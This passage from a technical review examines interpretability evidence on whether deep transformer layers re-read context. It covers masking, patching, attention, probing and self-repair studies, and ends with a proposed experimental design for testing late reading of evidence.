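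At layer 1, these patches changed the counting error by 47% to 50% of the true number. With ten records, the model's estimate would move about five closer to or further from the right answer. The effect fell below 5% above layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma, so the vectors at the records hardly mattered after those layers. The boundary in Qwen is close to the one at layer 24 in METER's masking test on Qwen3-4B, which has the same number of layers. Patching the records is a broader test than blocking the options, because it affects every later token that might read them.

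Other results from the same study are harder to reconcile with reading that stops at a clear point. At the answer position, the heads that attended most broadly to the records were mainly in layers 22 to 29 of Qwen and 30 to 36 of Gemma. Disabling the selected heads there changed the model's count by 54.5% of the true number of records in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads from the same layers. So in Gemma, the heads that seem to collect the records are in layers well above those where patching the records has an effect.

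These heads may also read copies of the information at other tokens, which could explain the gap, because disabling a head removes everything it contributes, not just what it reads from the records. The same gap would appear in a model whose upper layers reuse keys and values from lower layers, because a patch above those lower layers would not affect the keys and values the heads use. In Qwen, the two ranges overlap slightly, so the heads in layers 22 and 23 may do most of the reading.

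When the models reasoned in writing, they retrieved the records one at a time. Just before they wrote each item, certain heads attended mainly to the next record in the passage. The running count was also easier to identify from the model's vectors. In Qwen, with ten records, a simple classifier identified which record the model had reached 98% of the time from the vectors at the written items. When the model answered directly, the classifier managed 46% from the vectors at the records in the passage. The researchers' interventions suggest that the model uses the written list to keep an internal count, even when the items aren't numbered.

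Retrieval can still fail at each step. If the chance of missing any one record is $\gamma$ and the misses are independent, the chance of a correct count is

$$(1-\gamma)^N$$

for $N$ records. With a 2% chance of missing each record, a model would count 10 records correctly about 82% of the time and 20 records about 67% of the time. Longer passages make each retrieval harder. With five records and written reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B was right every time in passages of 1,000 tokens, but only 43.3% of the time at 20,000 tokens.

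Shan and colleagues found both early gathering and repeated reading in the same models on the same task. When a model answered directly, the records stopped mattering about two-thirds of the way through the layers in Qwen, but when it wrote out its reasoning, it went back to the passage for each item. METER's claim that deep layers don't revisit the evidence applies to a single pass through the model, not to how often a model returns to the passage while it writes.

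### Copying the evidence next to the question

A prompt can also give the model a second look at the evidence without asking it to reason in writing. In *ReContext*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) copied parts of a long text and placed them just before the question. To choose these parts, they ran the model on the whole prompt and found the tokens in the text that got the most attention from the last few tokens of the prompt. They then selected the sentences containing those tokens. The original text stays in place, so the model can still use anything the method missed.

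The method can repeat this step. In the second round, the model reads the prompt along with the sentences it copied in the first, which may direct its attention to related facts. In the key example, the first round might copy the sentence about the key, and the second might use "red box" to find the sentence about the cellar.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on eight sets of questions about texts of up to 128,000 tokens, using Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B. Mean accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.30. In a smaller comparison, the average score was 0.17 with one round and 0.22 with two. More rounds helped on some tasks but not on others. Copying the evidence also helped when Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning, raising its average score on three datasets from 28.0 to 32.6 out of 100.

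These gains suggest that the models often fail to use evidence that is already in the prompt. The gains are larger than the one or two points that Li and colleagues got by repeating the evidence in METER, but METER's passages are far shorter. In a text of 128,000 tokens, finding the relevant sentences is a much bigger part of the problem.

If copying mainly helped models to follow chains of facts, it should help most on HotpotQA's multi-document questions. But the gains there were mostly smaller than on the trivia questions in TriviaQA:

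| Model | HotpotQA, normal prompt | HotpotQA, evidence copied | TriviaQA, normal prompt | TriviaQA, evidence copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The main benefit therefore seems to be that the evidence is easier to find. The second round may help for the same reason, by finding sentences the first one missed.

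## What blocking and attention measurements can prove

ReContext chose sentences to copy based on how much attention the model already gave them, and copying them improved the answers. The model had therefore attended to useful evidence without making full use of it. Attention scores alone can't show whether deep layers re-read the evidence in a way that affects the answer, and blocking experiments also have limitations.

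### Attention without use

In *SelfElicit*, Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025) measured attention as a model generates the first token of its answer. They used six models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families and four sets of questions about supplied texts. In the deeper layers, sentences containing the evidence got much more attention per token than other sentences, even when the model answered wrongly.

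Another score, for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, measures how well attention picks out the evidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen evidence sentence gets more attention than a randomly chosen non-evidence sentence, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Layers | Score |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 59.0% |
| Second quarter | 74.8% |
| Third quarter | 91.7% |
| Top quarter | 91.0% |

These scores measure attention from the answer position, while METER's masking test covered only the options, so the two results don't contradict each other. The scores can't show whether the answers depended on that attention, because Liu and colleagues didn't block any of it.

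They tested whether the models could make better use of the evidence. They put markers around the sentences that the upper half of the layers attended to most, told the model that the markers showed important evidence, and asked the question again. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score rose from 58.9 to 68.5, compared with 60.7 when they marked the whole passage. So in at least some failures, the model had attended to the right sentences but still answered incorrectly.

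A model can also attend to the right sentence and take the wrong answer from it. One question was which team Lars Lunde played for when it lost the 1987 European Cup final. According to the passage, Bayern lost that final to FC Porto, but the model answered "FC Porto". Both names are in the same sentence, so attention measured per sentence can't distinguish the right reading from the wrong one.

Later work found the same gap in models that process images. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pictures in which people had marked the relevant region. Deeper layers attended more to that region than to the rest of the picture, whether or not the model answered correctly. However, *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of visual evidence, found that the match between attention and the relevant region peaks in the middle-to-late layers and drops sharply near the top.

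More attention doesn't reliably go with better answers. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models on questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X was false. All ten attended more to X when they answered wrongly, and the difference was significant in nine, even after allowing for the length of X. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports the opposite for tokens its researchers had marked as important. The attention ratio for these tokens was 0.60 to 0.65 in correct runs and 0.42 to 0.46 in incorrect ones. The paper presents this as a correlation, not a cause.

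A fall in attention is also ambiguous. Earlier work found that attention to the previous five tokens declines with depth, but Csordás and colleagues point out that higher layers may instead be attending to more distant text or to a broader set of tokens.

### Information that the model holds but does not report

Probes can find information that never reaches the answer. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave three models either 100 pairs of random codes or 30 documents, with only one pair or document relevant to the question. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the last token's vector to predict the relevant item's position. The best layer's probe was more accurate than the model's answers wherever that item appeared in the prompt. On the codes, the probe was almost always right, even when the model gave a wrong code or reported finding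 nothing.

Lu and colleagues summarise this as "know but don't tell", though they acknowledge that representing the information's location is different from representing the answer. Picking one of 100 positions is also easier than writing out a 128-bit code, so the two accuracies aren't directly comparable. Still, the result fits the two-step lookup that Prakash and colleagues found, since these models may have held the pointer to the answer but failed to retrieve it.

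In further tests with 35 to 50 documents, the models answered less accurately when the probe peaked in a later layer. Finding the evidence early may improve accuracy, or some positions may be harder for the models, which would both delay the peak and lower accuracy.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, probed for the answer itself. Their prompts assign words to keys, such as "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with filler in between, and then ask for one of the words. They trained the probe on trials in which Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong word. With filler stretches of 256 tokens, the probe recovered the right word from the final layer in 74% of these trials, but from the middle layer in only 8%. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time. With 512 tokens, recovery from the final layer fell to 39%.

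They describe the gap as a ratio:

$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

Here $V$ is the right word, $H$ is the final vector at the answer position, $Y$ is the candidate word the model ranks highest, and $I$ is mutual information. The model computes $Y$ from $H$, so the ratio can't exceed 1. A low ratio means the vector contains far more information about the right word than the answer does.

The right word seems to have become available mostly in the upper half of the model, which fits late reading. But the only step after the final layer turns the vector into logits, so the word may have arrived too late or in a form that this step doesn't use.

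Karim and colleagues found some causal evidence using activation patching. Copying the outputs of late attention layers from successful runs into failing ones restored the right word, while late MLPs had the opposite effect. Their sample command for repeating the Qwen test covers only the last eight layers, so that version can't show whether lower layers would also have helped.

A probe score that rises with depth doesn't prove that later layers keep reading the evidence. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, gave Llama 2 chat models true or false evidence about 50 well-known facts, then probed the last token of the question to see which kind the model had read. This information generally increased with depth. But once a lower layer has copied a fact to that token, the fact can stay in the residual stream for many layers, and an MLP can make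 it easier for a probe to extract without reading the evidence again.

### A smaller margin with the same answer

Ju and colleagues measured information in bits because probe accuracy was often too high to show differences between layers. Accuracy can hide differences in blocking experiments for a similar reason. Suppose a researcher blocks a link on four questions and measures the margin of the right option over its closest rival:

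| Question | Normal margin | Margin with the link blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The model answers all four questions correctly both times. But a margin of 4 makes the right option about 55 times as probable as its rival, while a margin of 1 makes it only 2.7 times as probable. The link provided most of the support for the answer, even though accuracy stayed the same.

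This also explains why blocking either of two routes can seem harmless when blocking both does serious damage. Suppose each route adds 3 to the margin, which would otherwise be −2. With both routes open, the margin is 4. Blocking one leaves 1, so the model still answers correctly, but blocking both leaves −2 and the model answers wrongly.

Margins have the opposite weakness, because they can change without changing which answer is ahead. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic prompts, patching the answer position changed the margin a great deal but seldom put the right answer ahead. A study therefore needs both measures.

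### What an unchanged score can rule out

Even if no answer changes, a small effect is still possible. If a block changes a fraction $r$ of answers in general, the chance of seeing no changes in $n$ independent questions is $(1-r)^n$. The largest rate that would still give this result 5% of the time is

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 500 questions, that is about 0.6%.

Li and colleagues don't state how many questions they used in METER's masking test, but it was probably 500 of each kind. The test requires passages with marked evidence, and they marked 500 by hand. The unblocked accuracy of 0.827 on discovery questions also matches the 82.67% they report for Qwen3-4B in the experiment that repeated the evidence.

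The 0.6% limit applies only if no individual answer changed, but Li and colleagues report that accuracy stayed the same. If the block had made 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, accuracy would be the same even though 8% of the answers had changed. The 95% interval for the true change in accuracy would then run from about −2.5 to +2.5 percentage points.

### How much METER's masking test supports

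The shallow block in METER's test covers twice as many layers as the deep one, but this alone doesn't explain the results. If every layer mattered equally, the model should have lost about 62 correct answers out of 500 with the deep block, half as many as with the shallow one, but it lost none.

A bigger problem is that no block covered only the middle of the model. Blocking layers 13 to 24 might also have had no effect, if the first 12 layers had already moved the necessary information from the evidence to the options. The result for layers 25 to 36 would then not show that deep layers are special, because blocking any later band of 12 layers might have no effect.

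Even the shallow block hardly changed accuracy on the intervention and counterfactual questions, so the null result for the deep block on those questions is uninformative. The only evidence for the claim about deep layers therefore comes from discovery questions in one model with 4 billion parameters.

The shallow block also left accuracy on discovery questions at 0.579, preserving about 60% of the model's advantage over guessing. But guessing may be the wrong baseline, since the model may rule out some options without the evidence. Running the model without the marked evidence would show how much that evidence adds to accuracy. Li and colleagues also didn't block an equal amount of other text, so some of the drop may come from disturbing the model rather than from withholding the evidence.

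The result for the upper third is more reliable. On discovery questions, Qwen3-4B keeps its accuracy without the options attending to the marked evidence in layers 25 to 36. A disruptive method tends to create false losses of accuracy rather than hide real ones, and there were no higher layers where the options could still attend to the evidence. The size of the early drop also makes it likely that the options' attention in the first 24 layers matters for many answers. Neither finding shows how the deep layers affect the margin or what the answer position reads.

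### When gradients vanish

METER's layer-by-layer picture depends mostly on saliency scores, which shrink as the model becomes more confident. Take a question with two possible answers and a margin $m$ in favour of the right one. The probability of the right answer is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, the loss is $L = -\log p$, and its gradient with respect to an attention weight $A$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = -(1-p)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A}$$

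Suppose a link has a weight of 0.3 and the margin grows by 10 per unit of weight, so the link adds 3 to the margin. If the total margin is 1, then $1-p$ is 0.27 and the link scores 0.3 × 10 × 0.27 = 0.81. If the total margin is 8, then $1-p$ is about 0.0003 and the link scores only 0.001, even though it still adds 3 to the margin.

Within a single question, $1-p$ is the same for every layer, so it can't explain why the flow from the evidence falls with depth. It can distort comparisons between questions, because an average of raw scores mostly reflects the questions on which the model was unsure. Li and colleagues report scores that add up to 1 for each kind of question. The factor largely cancels if they rescaled the scores separately for each question, but their formula doesn't include this step.

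Gradients can also vanish inside the model. If two routes deliver the same fact and a later step needs only one copy, slightly weakening either route has almost no effect. Both routes then score close to zero, even though the model would fail if it lost both. A low saliency score for late attention to the evidence therefore only weakly suggests that the model isn't re-reading it.

### Damage and compensation

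Blocking can also put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) replaced the output of single attention heads with zeros, with the head's average output, or with its output on unrelated text. Removing a head's contribution often made the residual stream vector smaller, and the final normalisation step then scaled up what remained. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, this happened 91% of the time with output from unrelated text, 99% with averages and 100% with zeros. For another head, zeroing the output sometimes raised the score of the right token, even though the head had supported that token.

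Those experiments disabled whole heads. Li and colleagues zeroed attention weights after the softmax, which also removes part of a head's output, so it could cause a milder version of the same problem.

Later parts of a model may also compensate for what the researcher removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts about memorised facts. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often made up part of the lost effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit (its score), also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that had contributed 3 would seem to contribute only 0.9. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is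 unimportant because removing it has a weak effect.

Rushing and Nanda found similar compensation for single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. They compared how much a head directly adds to the right token's logit with how much that logit falls when they disable the head. If the head adds 0.5 but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They estimate that the normalisation step may account for around 30% of the compensation.

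*Copy Suppression* (2023) studies a model that has to name the right person in a sentence. After the researchers disabled three heads that copy the name, backup heads attended to the name more, while heads that normally lower its score attended to it less.

In METER's deep block, the options could not read the evidence later, but the answer position could have compensated by drawing more on the passage. Compensation is usually incomplete, so a drop in the margin might have revealed it even though the answers stayed the same.

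### A decisive test

A better test would divide the layers into equal thirds, which in Qwen3-4B are layers 1 to 12, 13 to 24 and 25 to 36. In each third, researchers would block attention to the evidence from three groups of tokens: the options, the answer position, and all other later tokens. They would block each group alone, each pair, and all three together, making seven conditions per third.

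Each blocking experiment needs a matched control in which the same tokens lose access to an equal amount of non-evidence text at a similar distance. Researchers would repeat the control with many random choices of text. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a related design that samples random sets of heads at every layer and makes them attend equally to all permitted positions. The attention weights still add up to 1, which avoids one source of distortion, but the heads still take in some of the evidence.

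It may be better to replace the evidence's keys and values with those from a passage that states a different fact, and let only the chosen tokens read the replacement. The vectors then stay close to normal. If the chosen tokens still read the evidence in that third of the layers, the answer should move towards the one the other passage supports. General damage to the model would be unlikely to cause that shift.

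Researchers should record the margin on every question and count how many answers change in each direction. If the change in margin has a standard deviation of 1.5 across questions, 500 questions are enough to estimate the mean change to within about 0.13. To rule out a rate of changed answers above 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 questions and find no changed answers. METER has enough passages for that, but someone would have to mark the evidence in most of them.

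The test should cover at least the three models whose saliency scores Li and colleagues reported, plus some larger ones. It should include prompts that put the options before the passage. Models choose poorly among options in that order, so the test should also include some questions that only require copying a name. Earlier experiments found that upper layers read the source for such questions, and a test that fails to detect this can't show that upper layers don't read the source elsewhere.

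| Result in the top third, compared with the controls | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| No block lowers the margin, even with all three groups blocked | The model doesn't need to re-read the evidence tokens there for these questions |
| Only blocks that include the answer position lower it | The options have finished reading, but the answer position has not |
| Only joint blocks lower it | Different tokens can supply the same fact, so METER's test would miss the reading |
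| The margin falls but the answers stay the same | Late reading adds support that the answer doesn't depend on |
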